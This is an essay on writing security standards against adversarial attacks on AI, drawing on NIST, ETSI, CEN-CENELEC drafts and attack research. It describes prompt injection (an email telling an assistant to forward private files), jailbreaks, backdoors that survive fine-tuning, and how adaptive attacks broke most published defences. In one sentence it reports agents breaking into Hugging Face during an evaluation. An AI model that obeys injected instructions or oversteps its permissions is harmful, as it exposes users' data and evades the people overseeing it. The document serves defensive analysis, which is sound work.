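# Standards for defending AI systems against adversarial attacks

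## Adversarial attacks, and what a standard is

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system err, misbehave or reveal protected information. A car's camera that misreads a road sign in fog has made an ordinary error, but if someone altered the sign to cause the misreading, the camera has been attacked. Attackers can tamper with the data developers use to build the system, manipulate the inputs it receives in use, or study its outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces these attacks to the statistical nature of the technology. A machine-learning model takes its behaviour from patterns in data, so there is often no faulty line of code to correct.

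A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out what a product or organisation must do to conform. A standard for defending against adversarial attacks is difficult to write because the attacks keep changing, but its requirements must still be ones that a company can carry out and an outsider can check.

### The main attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and crafts an input to fool it, such as a stop sign altered so that a car's vision system mistakes it for a speed-limit sign. Researchers call this input an adversarial example, and people often notice nothing odd about it.

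Poisoning happens earlier, while developers are still building the model. For example, if a spam filter learns from the messages its users report, spammers who get enough misleading messages into those reports can teach it to let their mail through. Researchers had demonstrated poisoning of spam filters by 2008. The term also covers tampering with ready-made components, which matters more now that many companies start from a model somebody else trained. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a backdoor (a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour) stayed in such a model even after its new owners trained it further.

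In a confidentiality attack, the attacker tries to extract training data, the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), or the hidden instructions that a developer places before every conversation. For example, an attacker might query a hospital's diagnostic model until its answers reveal whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.

Language models introduced two more kinds of attack, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as a threatening letter. In indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. For example, a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, one of the messages tells the assistant to forward a private document to a stranger, and the assistant does so. This can happen because a language model receives data and instructions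 through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes text that it should only have stored.

### How NIST sorts them

Anyone who writes requirements needs to know more about an attack than its name, such as when the attacker gets in and what he has to control. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy for this purpose. Its March 2025 edition, AI 100-2 E2025, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks along five axes.

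One way to classify attacks is by the type of system. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. How the system learns also matters. Model poisoning, for example, is a particular concern in federated learning, where many participants jointly train one model by each sending in updates. Another way is by the stage of the life cycle, which separates attacks during training (poisoning) from attacks on a deployed system (evasion, data extraction, prompt injection).

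An attacker may want to stop other people from using the system, make it produce wrong results that suit the attacker, or obtain restricted information. NIST calls these goals availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. For generative systems, NIST adds misuse enablement, the goal of getting around restrictions the system's owner has imposed, which includes jailbreaks.

Capability means what the attacker can control. The list for predictive systems has six entries, including control of part of the training data, control of the model, and permission to send queries. An attacker of a generative system may also control resources, meaning the documents or web pages that the system reads while it runs. Indirect prompt injection requires only control of resources, so the attacker may never access the system directly.

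The last axis is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system and may only be able to send it queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. White-box knowledge is a strong assumption, but researchers make it to test how a system performs in the worst case. They also count adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to defeat, as white-box attacks.

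These categories matter to a standard because a defence works against some combinations of them and not others. A cap on the number of queries hampers an attacker who has to probe a black box thousands of times, but does nothing about one who edits a web page and waits for an AI assistant to read it. A standard also needs to be specific about the attacker's goals. NIST's index places indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, so a requirement to "prevent prompt injection" would leave open which harm counts as a failure.

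NIST describes its guidance as voluntary and without legal force. In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because they say it depends too much on the application. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released SP 2400-102 E2026, a draft successor to the 2025 edition, with comments due by 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions, and adds an index of attacks on them. It also replaces "AI systems" with "SI systems", for "Super Intelligence".

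### Requirements, recommendations and law

Standards bodies use "shall" for a requirement, which a company must meet to conform, and "should" for a recommendation, which it can set aside and still conform. Under the European Telecommunications Standards Institute's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), developers "shall" ensure that the models they release have been tested as part of a security assessment. Developers and operators "should" use independent testers, so a company whose own staff do all the testing can still conform.

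A standard is not binding by itself. Companies adopt one because customers ask for it, because a contract requires it, or because they want a recognised way to show that they took care. A law is binding on those it covers, but legislators tend to write technical duties in broad terms, so somebody has to work out what they mean for an actual product.

In the EU, a harmonised standard is one that the European standards organisations draft at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the Commission has assessed the standard and published its reference in the Official Journal of the EU, providers who apply it gain what the Commission's Joint Research Centre calls a presumption of conformity. This means authorities start by assuming that the provider has met the legal requirement the standard covers. A provider may choose another route, but must then show compliance without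 that presumption.

In May 2023 the Commission adopted its request for standards under the EU's AI Act, and CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, accepted it. The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, did not reach the Official Journal until 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). It deals with quality management, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) ties the standard's presumption of conformity to Article 17 of the Act. Following EN 18286 therefore gives a provider no presumption about resistance to attack.

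### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. High-risk systems include many used in biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The requirement will apply in two steps, in December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

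The article also names what the technical defences have to address. The draft standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), carries the list over into its scope:

- data poisoning, through the training dataset
- model poisoning, through pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

A provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks, "where appropriate". Prevention is only one of the five, which suggests that the legislators expected some attacks to succeed. The defences must also suit the circumstances and the risks. That is sensible for a law covering both exam-marking software and border control, but it gives engineers no numerical target.

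The list does not name jailbreaks or prompt injection. Prompt injection, such as an instruction planted in an email, can plausibly count as an input designed to make a model err. A jailbreak fits that description less well, because the user gets what he asked for and the output is a mistake only under the developer's rules. "Model flaws" is also an odd entry, because a flaw is a weakness that an attacker might exploit rather than an attack, and it can remain in a model for years without anyone attacking it.

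### EN 304 223 and prEN 18282

ETSI adopted its baseline standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, after publishing an earlier version as a technical specification that April. It has 13 principles in five life-cycle phases: four for secure design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for end of life. Each principle contains numbered provisions, most of them addressed to developers, to the operators who deploy a system, or to the custodians of its data. The standard covers AI models and systems in general, including generative ones, but ETSI did not design it for academics who build systems purely for research. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. It is still not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The Commission addressed its request for harmonised standards to CEN and CENELEC,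 and ETSI lists the Act only among its informative references, so following all 13 principles creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15(5).

The draft prEN 18282 ("pr" marks a draft) is narrower and more closely tied to the law. A joint CEN and CENELEC committee wrote it to support Article 15(5), primarily for high-risk systems, though providers of other systems can use it. It covers only risks specific to AI and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. The provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, then selects measures, tests them and documents the result. CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution works. But the draft also lets a provider substitute other measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the technical documentation justifies the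 choice, so how objective the criteria are in practice will depend a good deal on who reviews that justification.

ETSI counts data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, whereas prEN 18282 uses "adversarial attacks" in its heading for evasion and covers poisoning in separate clauses. The draft's definition of data poisoning includes data that a system retrieves while in use, as well as training data. Planting a misleading document in a company's database could therefore count as data poisoning, and also as indirect prompt injection if the document contains instructions for the company's chatbot. The label matters because CEN-CENELEC arrange the measures by type of attack. Data poisoning has separate sub-clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control, while the threats specific to generative models share one clause of about a page.

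National bodies put the draft out for public enquiry in mid-May 2026; in Germany, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the closing date. Normally a formal vote on the revised text follows. However, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a set of AI Act standards could skip the vote if their enquiry went well, with comments from the enquiry held for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes that route, objections raised during the enquiry would not change its first edition.

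By mid-2026 the catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft showed a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. The wider programme had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Politis' *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ* summarises a European Parliament research note from October 2026, which listed one published harmonised standard, on quality management, and described the rest as still in development. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). prEN 18282 is still a draft, and the committee warns on its cover that the text can change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard.

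## How a defence standard differs from attack research

Whatever the final text of prEN 18282 requires, a provider that follows it will be claiming that its system can withstand attacks, including ones nobody has tried yet. Attack researchers never have to make this kind of claim, because they need only one attack that works.

### One success against every attempt

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) described this as an asymmetry. We can observe that a system is insecure when someone breaks into it, but no observation can establish that it is secure. A year without a break-in might mean that the defences are good, or that nobody tried very hard.

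No system can resist every conceivable attack, so a standard has to set a limit, called the attack budget, on the attacks it covers. The budget might include every change to an image below a certain size, or everything an attacker could type in 100 attempts. An attack researcher has to show that at least one attack within the budget succeeds, whereas meeting the standard requires evidence that none does, or at least that none succeeds more often than a stated rate.

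Tests can supply only part of that evidence. If the best attack a tester can find fools a classifier on 20% of images, the strongest attack in A must fool it on at least 20%, but could fool it on 90%. In some narrow cases, a mathematical proof can cover all of A. Otherwise, a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) puts it.

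A failed attack can reflect a weak attacker rather than a strong defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist prompt injection, also tested a tool that improves its injections by trial and error. Against most of the systems, the tool never earned any reward, so it had no way to distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones. This could have been presented as a perfect score, but *RAISED* leaves the results out and states that a failed run is no evidence of robustness against adaptive attacks.

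The measured success rate of an attack also depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where indirect prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If a standard let a provider quote the 4.7% figure without the number of attempts, a customer would learn very little from it.

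Because of Herley's asymmetry, a standard's list of required measures will tend to grow. Attack researchers can show that a measure is insufficient, but nobody can show that it is unnecessary. If a company goes ten years without a required filter and suffers no harm, the committee can always reply that the company was lucky. The committee therefore needs other grounds for removing a measure, such as its cost.

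Safety engineers present claims of this sort in an assurance case, which *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* breaks down into a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that links the two. The hard part here is arguing that a finite number of failed attacks justifies confidence about the rest of A.

### Problems, systems and scores

Researchers choose problems that will teach them something. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of whether language models can break published defences, academics don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, and published attacks tend to reveal new failure modes that affect many defences. Nicholas Carlini, one of the field's best-known attackers, wrote in his slides *attacks that matter* (2021), "I don't care if a defense is robust"; he wanted to learn something new. A standards committee does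 have to care whether a defence is robust, so it would be negligent to leave out an old attack that anyone can copy from a website, even though the attack no longer interests researchers.

Researchers also tend to study models, whereas attackers face whole systems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as those that need many queries, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The attacker may get no immediate response and may not know that a model was involved. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) likewise argues that academics often study models in isolation, although companies run them inside larger pipelines.

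Testing a model on its own can make a product look less secure than it is, because a fragile model may be protected by defences that an attacker can't get past, or more secure than it is, if a robust model is connected to a tool that anyone can misuse. A standard therefore has to apply to the whole system as a company runs it.

Scoring differs too. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, and they often count the queries an attack uses. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, which Apruzzese and colleagues examined, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. The winner's attack needed fewer queries, but a criminal paying for the team's time might have preferred the other one. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from the four leading security conferences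 of 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

Nasr and colleagues say they studied whether someone with ample computing power can break a defence, not how hard it is to break. That difficulty matters a lot for a standard, because a defence that makes an attack unprofitable may be good enough for a spam filter even if a determined laboratory could defeat it.

### The record of broken defences

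In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine defences against adversarial examples, all from papers just accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. They circumvented seven, as they reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Attackers of image classifiers commonly use gradients, which measure how each small change to the input would alter the output. Some defences made gradient calculations fail without removing the underlying weakness, so attackers who changed their method still succeeded.

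Many designers therefore began testing their defences against attackers who know how the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then circumvented thirteen more defences whose designers had already attempted such adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. All of them would have met a standard that only required testing with adaptive attacks.

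Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 recent language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had published attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. Zhan and colleagues had earlier bypassed all eight of the defences against indirect prompt injection that they tested, each more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

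The 2026 studies report somewhat less bleak results, partly because some of them assume weaker attackers. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with an automated attacker that isn't told which defence it faces and gets feedback only on whether an injection worked. One detector, PIGuard, had stopped every attack in a fixed test set but let 28% through once the attacker adapted. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% success rate against the same detector with a stronger attacker and a different set-up. Measured robustness depends on the attacker and the set-up, so a pass mark that didn't specify the attacker would be meaningless. Some defences remained effective, especially ones that restrict what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

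*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, against defences on one small model, the strongest fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the strongest adaptive attacks 41.8%. On a second model, the average gap was 11.5 percentage points.

The best result for a defender comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine defence configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent random trials, the true leak rate would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But attacks need not resemble a random sample, so this limit may not hold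 in practice. The attackers were also trying to extract secrets that the researchers had embedded in the system, and a program can find those in a reply much more easily than it can recognise dangerous advice, for example.

In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) still concluded that prompt injection "is not solved", and found that defending models did worse as the attacking model got stronger. On one set of 80 scenarios, an existing attack tool broke 2, while the study's own attacker broke 6 with only 25 queries. Testing with only the existing tool would have underestimated the vulnerability.

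These totals are strong evidence that designers' own success figures have been a poor guide to how a defence performs when somebody else attacks it, so a standard shouldn't accept those figures as proof. The totals don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because researchers choose what to attack and a successful attack is easier to publish than a failed one.

### Whether the attacks are realistic

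A standard that followed the research too closely could have the opposite problem and make companies pay for protection against attacks that nobody carries out. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this criticism of research on images in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. In that research, the attacker usually gets a randomly chosen image and may alter it only slightly, ideally so little that a person sees no difference. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would have to work under this limit and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing can alter the picture noticeably because their viewers put up with it.

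Gilmer and colleagues also tested what was then the best defence against small changes on a standard set of handwritten digits. When they altered only the background, leaving the digits readable, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the model, typically after about six tries. The defence worked against the small changes it was designed for, but gave very little protection against an attacker who wasn't limited to them.

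They add that many defences increase a model's errors on normal inputs, which helps an attacker who submits such inputs until the model gets one wrong. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in part. He thought designers should estimate how often an attacker is present and use that to weigh errors on normal inputs against errors under attack. Based on figures reproduced in the paper, one defence was worth the loss of accuracy on normal inputs only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. This seems a useful calculation to include in a standard, although few companies will know how often they face attackers.

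Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for real attacks and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. The pages they examined in detail used simple, decades-old tricks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, reports that crude methods also fool many vision models.

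The researchers examined only pages that the detector had flagged as uncertain, so this evidence would miss an adversarial example good enough to make the detector confident that the page was safe. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but write that nobody can prove it yet. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese for this, so it adds little independent support.

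A related complaint is that machine learning may be the wrong place for the defence. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases and repeatedly objects that existing techniques outside machine learning could have largely prevented the attack or its success.

Defenders of artificial problems reply that these expose weaknesses ordinary tests miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that a model can beat people at a task and still do no better than random guessing when an attacker changes its inputs slightly. That tells us something about how the model works even if no criminal ever exploits the weakness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that resistance to small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

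I think a standard can therefore use such tests mainly to identify vulnerable models. An attacker who may make any change to an image may also make a small one, so a model that fails the artificial test would also fail a realistic one if the attacker has the same knowledge and access. Passing is much weaker evidence, as the handwritten digits example showed.

The complaint about realism applies much less to language models. The attacker in *AutoDojo* needs only to post text that an agent will read and to rent time on a commercial model. But Rando and colleagues argue that the problems have also become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Research on images had a clear goal (a wrong label) and a clear limit, for example that no pixel may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. A jailbreaker can type anything, and people disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Companies also update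 their models without announcement, so two teams may not be testing the same system. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

They also report the opposing view, that the problems only look harder because researchers have turned to real ones. Both views could be true, and either way a standards committee faces the same difficulty, which it can reduce by choosing outcomes that are easy to check. For example, whether an assistant sent an email without authorisation is a question of fact, but deciding whether its advice was "harmful" may need a panel.

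### Disclosure and secrecy

Some people will object that if a published standard lists the threats every provider must consider and the measures they may use, attackers can read it to look for what is missing. Harmonised standards might increase the risk, because if many companies install the same defence, one successful attack could work against all of them.

*Safe-by-Design in Engineering* summarises Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in security engineering, as the rule that security shouldn't depend on keeping the mechanism secret. Cryptographers follow it. When NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, it asked entrants to include an analysis of their ciphers' security. *Status Report on the First Round* records that one entrant offered a mathematical proof of resistance to certain attacks, and other researchers responded with attacks that fell outside the proof's assumptions. Finding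 these attacks during the competition was much better than finding them after banks had adopted the cipher.

The analogy with AI is imperfect. A cipher's secrecy lies in its key, which the owner can replace if it leaks, but a language model has no equivalent. Hiding a defence can also help a little. Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time against one defence, MELON, without using any knowledge of its design, and 95% once they simulated an attacker who knew it fully. Secrecy lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common. That is a fair reason to use such a defence, but a provider shouldn't be able to meet a standard with that defence alone.

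The opposite objection is that a standard without attack research is empty. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security claims to scientific theories, which improve when somebody finds a counterexample. For example, a committee that approved defences on their published results in early 2025 would have accepted most of the 12 that Nasr and colleagues later broke. They published their work because they believed that, without capable public tests, companies would deploy defences that only appear robust. Rando and colleagues similarly argue that secrecy may protect users for a while but prevents the rigorous testing that would reveal whether the protection is real.

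A standard can draw on attack research without reprinting it. The threats are already public in NIST's taxonomy, so listing them gives attackers little new information. Publishing a working attack on a particular product, however, puts that product's users at risk until the provider has a fix.

The standard should also leave out exact test inputs, mainly because developers could train their models to pass a test they know. Ma and colleagues warn that a defence can score well on a fixed set of attacks by relying on superficial features of the wording, which doesn't help when an attacker rewords the request.

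A standard can require a provider to disclose what goals the testers pursued, what access they had, how many attempts they were allowed, which kinds of attack they covered and left out, and how often they succeeded. For example, a provider might report that an outside team with full knowledge of the defences made 1,000 attempts to get an assistant to send a private file to a stranger, and succeeded 12 times. A customer can use that information, but an attacker gains little from it because the testers and the provider can keep the 12 successful inputs private.

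Testers need to see much more than the public does. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of every defence in the system, because if testers have to guess how the defences work, the test mostly measures how well they guess.

Withholding the attacks makes results harder to check. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* criticises earlier adaptive attacks for lacking reproducible implementations, and Apruzzese and colleagues found that only half of the papers they surveyed had released code available. If the successful inputs are confidential, a second team of testers should be able to obtain them and run them on a recorded version of the system. Otherwise the public has only the first team's report as evidence for the 12.

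## Stating what is protected, and from whom

A customer can learn little from a report of 12 successful attacks in 1,000 attempts without knowing what the testers were after and what the rules let them do. The threat model sets those terms by stating what the provider is protecting, from which attacker, and what access, knowledge and resources that attacker has. ETSI's EN 304 223 requires threat modelling. In CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18282, threat modelling takes up clauses 5 to 9, before the measures begin in clause 10. The full draft costs at least €149.80 from DIN, the German standards body, but the contents list, introduction and first definitions are free and show this order.

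CEN-CENELEC also give four principles for interpreting the draft. Principle 1 covers which systems the draft applies to, and principle 2 covers how it relates to other requirements. Principle 3 lets a provider substitute measures, and in principle 4 CEN-CENELEC acknowledge that nobody can eliminate every risk.

### From the asset to the remaining risk

Imagine a gate at a research laboratory. An employee holds up her badge, and a camera compares her face with the photo on file.

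Clause 5 sets out the framework, including how threats, vulnerabilities and measures relate. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, and a threat is something that could exploit it. If the gate sometimes accepts a printed photo, that is a vulnerability, and an intruder who could print one is a threat. The provider has to match vulnerabilities with threats, because a weakness that nobody can exploit may not need a measure.

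The provider then describes the circumstances (clause 6), which CEN-CENELEC define as short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk. They call long-term factors the "environment". At the gate, a night shift without a guard is a circumstance, and the building's single entrance is part of the environment. Clause 6 also covers assets, meaning whatever is worth protecting. Annex D, on AI-specific assets, is normative, so it forms part of the requirements. Annex A, which includes examples of threats and vulnerabilities, is informative, so a provider can treat it as advice.

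A statement of what is protected should name the property to protect as well as the asset, because an attacker can harm an asset in different ways. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, sorts attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. At the gate, the stored photos need confidentiality, the decision to open needs integrity, and the gate needs to be available to staff at eight in the morning. Protecting one property can damage another. If the gate blocks a badge after three failed tries, an intruder gets fewer chances, but anyone who picks up a colleague's badge can lock her out.

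*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls the question of what to protect "robustness of what", as opposed to "robustness to what". It gives the example of a video filter for children, where blocking some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A laboratory would probably make a similar choice and accept a gate that sometimes turns away its own staff.

Vulnerabilities (clause 7) come before threats (clause 8). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends much the same approach in its guide to the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements: list the assets and the actors connected with them, look for vulnerabilities, put controls in place and review them periodically. A provider that works this way can easily miss a weakness it has never heard of. AESIA warns against treating its guide as exhaustive, and its own list includes attacks not named in Article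 15(5), such as side-channel attacks, in which somebody learns about a model from its power consumption or response times. After considering threats, the provider should therefore look for more vulnerabilities.

To describe a threat, the provider has to state who the attacker is, what they can access, what they know and how much they can try (the attack budget). In CEN-CENELEC's contents list, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge have their own heading only in clause 11, on testing, which comes after the selection of measures. By then, a provider could choose an attacker whom its measures already stop. A standard should require the provider to state all four points in writing before selecting measures.

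Clause 9 deals with risks, so the provider needs to state there what the harm is and who would suffer it. Two European drafts differ somewhat on whose harm they cover. In prEN 18282, a note to the definition of cybersecurity risk refers to harm to an organisation, although the introduction also mentions safety, health and fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228:2026* (2026), the companion draft on risk management, covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and is not intended for risks that organisations face. If a competitor copies the gate's model by querying it repeatedly, the vendor loses money but perhaps nobody else is harmed, whereas an intruder who gets in may endanger the staff. Describing both as "unauthorised access" would hide who is harmed in each case.

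Finally, the provider records the risk that remains after the measures are in place and decides whether to accept it. CEN-CENELEC's risk-management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for this decision but specifies no acceptable level of risk. Two gate makers could therefore both meet this requirement while accepting very different chances of admitting an intruder.

### Three systems and their attackers

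The table fills in the template for the gate and two other invented systems. The chatbot works for an online shop and can give vouchers to customers with a valid complaint. The email agent reads its owner's mail and sends replies and files on her behalf.

| | Face-verification gate | Customer-service chatbot | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | The decision to open | The power to issue vouchers of up to €50 | The owner's files, and the power to send them |
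| Property to protect | Integrity: the gate opens only for the badge's owner | Integrity: vouchers go only to customers with a valid complaint | Confidentiality: files go only to people the owner has chosen |
| Attacker | An outsider with a stolen badge | A customer | A stranger who emails the owner |
| Access | Stands in front of the camera | Types in the chat window | Sends emails and attachments, and never uses the agent |
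| Knowledge | Knows the model of gate and has practised on one | Has read other people's tricks online, but not the hidden instructions | Knows which agent the owner uses and has practised on a copy |
| Attack budget | Anything he can wear or hold; three tries per badge | Any text; 100 messages a day | Any content; 100 emails in a month |
| Harm | An intruder reaches the laboratory and its staff | The shop pays for false complaints | Private files reach a stranger |
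| Remaining risk | A very good mask may work; a guard reviews the day's entries | Some false complaints succeed; the shop accepts losses of €500 a month | The owner may approve a bad message without reading it |

The gate has the most traditional attacker, an outsider who wants to get in. The shop can't keep its attacker out, because he is a customer and the chatbot is there to talk to him. The email agent's attacker is a stranger, and the victim is the user. Checking who has logged in doesn't protect her, because the stranger never logs in and the agent acts with her permissions.

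Each column covers only one attacker, and a real system would need several columns. For example, the agent's owner might try to get it to write threatening letters, or a laboratory employee might lend his badge to a friend.

The chatbot's customer also raises a legal difficulty. CEN-CENELEC describe the aim of prEN 18282 as resilience against "unauthorized third parties", and their definition of AI cybersecurity, taken from recital 76 of the AI Act, refers to "malicious third parties". A customer with an account is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets robustness under Article 15 more broadly, as covering both users and third parties who deliberately try to get around a system's safeguards.

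The broader reading seems better. CEN-CENELEC define direct prompt injection, in which someone types the instructions into the system himself, as an attack. They also want providers to take foreseeable misuse into account, and their draft on risk management includes a note that such misuse can be intentional. But providers shouldn't have to piece this together from definitions. A standard could attach authorisation to actions instead of people. The shop has authorised the customer to ask about his order, but not to award himself a voucher. Nobody would then have to prove malice, which matters because a teenager who tricks the chatbot for fun costs the shop as much as a fraudster does.

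### What falls outside

If a thief steals the gate administrator's password and replaces an employee's stored photo with his own, the gate will correctly match his face to the photo and let him in. Training the model to resist masks would not help, because the model is working correctly. Preventing this attack requires ordinary IT security, which prEN 18282 presupposes. Under principle 2, the draft complements IT security requirements and does not replace them.

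The boundary is less clear when someone breaks into a server and alters the training data. Ordinary security should stop the break-in, but detecting that the data would make the model learn something false requires methods specific to AI. Bezombes and colleagues argue that general standards can address much of this problem because AI is essentially software, and data poisoning is a form of data manipulation. They also note that compliance with ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard on managing information security, applies to an organisation and not to a particular system. A vendor's certificate would therefore not establish that the photos behind this gate are safe. The threat model should list their safety as an assumption and name whoever is responsible for maintaining it.

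*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes recital 77 of the EU AI Act, which concerns high-risk systems that also fall under the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products. Providers of these systems may show that they comply with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the general rules. If they do so, their risk assessment should still consider AI-specific weaknesses such as data poisoning.

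Random faults are also a separate matter. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists "lack of robustness" and vulnerability to attacks as different sources of risk under Article 15. The European committees are also covering robustness in a separate part, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry shows that work on it began on 4 August 2026.

The separation exists because chance and an attacker produce failures differently. Suppose low sun blinds the camera for one minute a day, and during that minute the gate admits anyone with a badge. If entries were spread evenly over 24 hours, only 1 in 1,440 would fall in that minute, and very few of those would involve a stolen badge. As a random fault, this might be tolerable. But an intruder with a stolen badge who knows about the fault will wait for that minute and get in every time. CEN-CENELEC define risk as a combination of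 the probability of harm and its severity. For attacks, that probability depends on what the attacker knows, so a provider can't simply reuse the failure rate from its ordinary tests.

After an incident, it may be hard to tell which kind of failure occurred. A log might show only that the gate accepted the wrong face. Bezombes and colleagues therefore consider it important to work out whether and when a malicious actor has caused a failure. The provider can keep separate threat models and fault analyses, but investigators will need both.

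The draft prEN 18282 also doesn't cover harm that occurs without an attacker. For example, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, but no third party had manipulated them. Such harm is a matter for general risk management, and a buyer shouldn't assume that a conforming system is safe from it.

### Setting the attack budget

If the provider sets the budget too narrowly, attackers can use a route that nobody has tested. CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input that differs slightly from a typical or expected one. A provider that based its budget on this definition might test the gate against faint patterns on a face and never try a rubber mask. CEN-CENELEC's definition of model evasion is a safer starting point because it covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, however much the attacker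 changes the input.

The email agent could have the same problem if its provider tests only the text of emails but the agent also opens attachments and calendar invitations. A simple precaution is to list everything the system reads and require a written reason for each item the budget leaves out.

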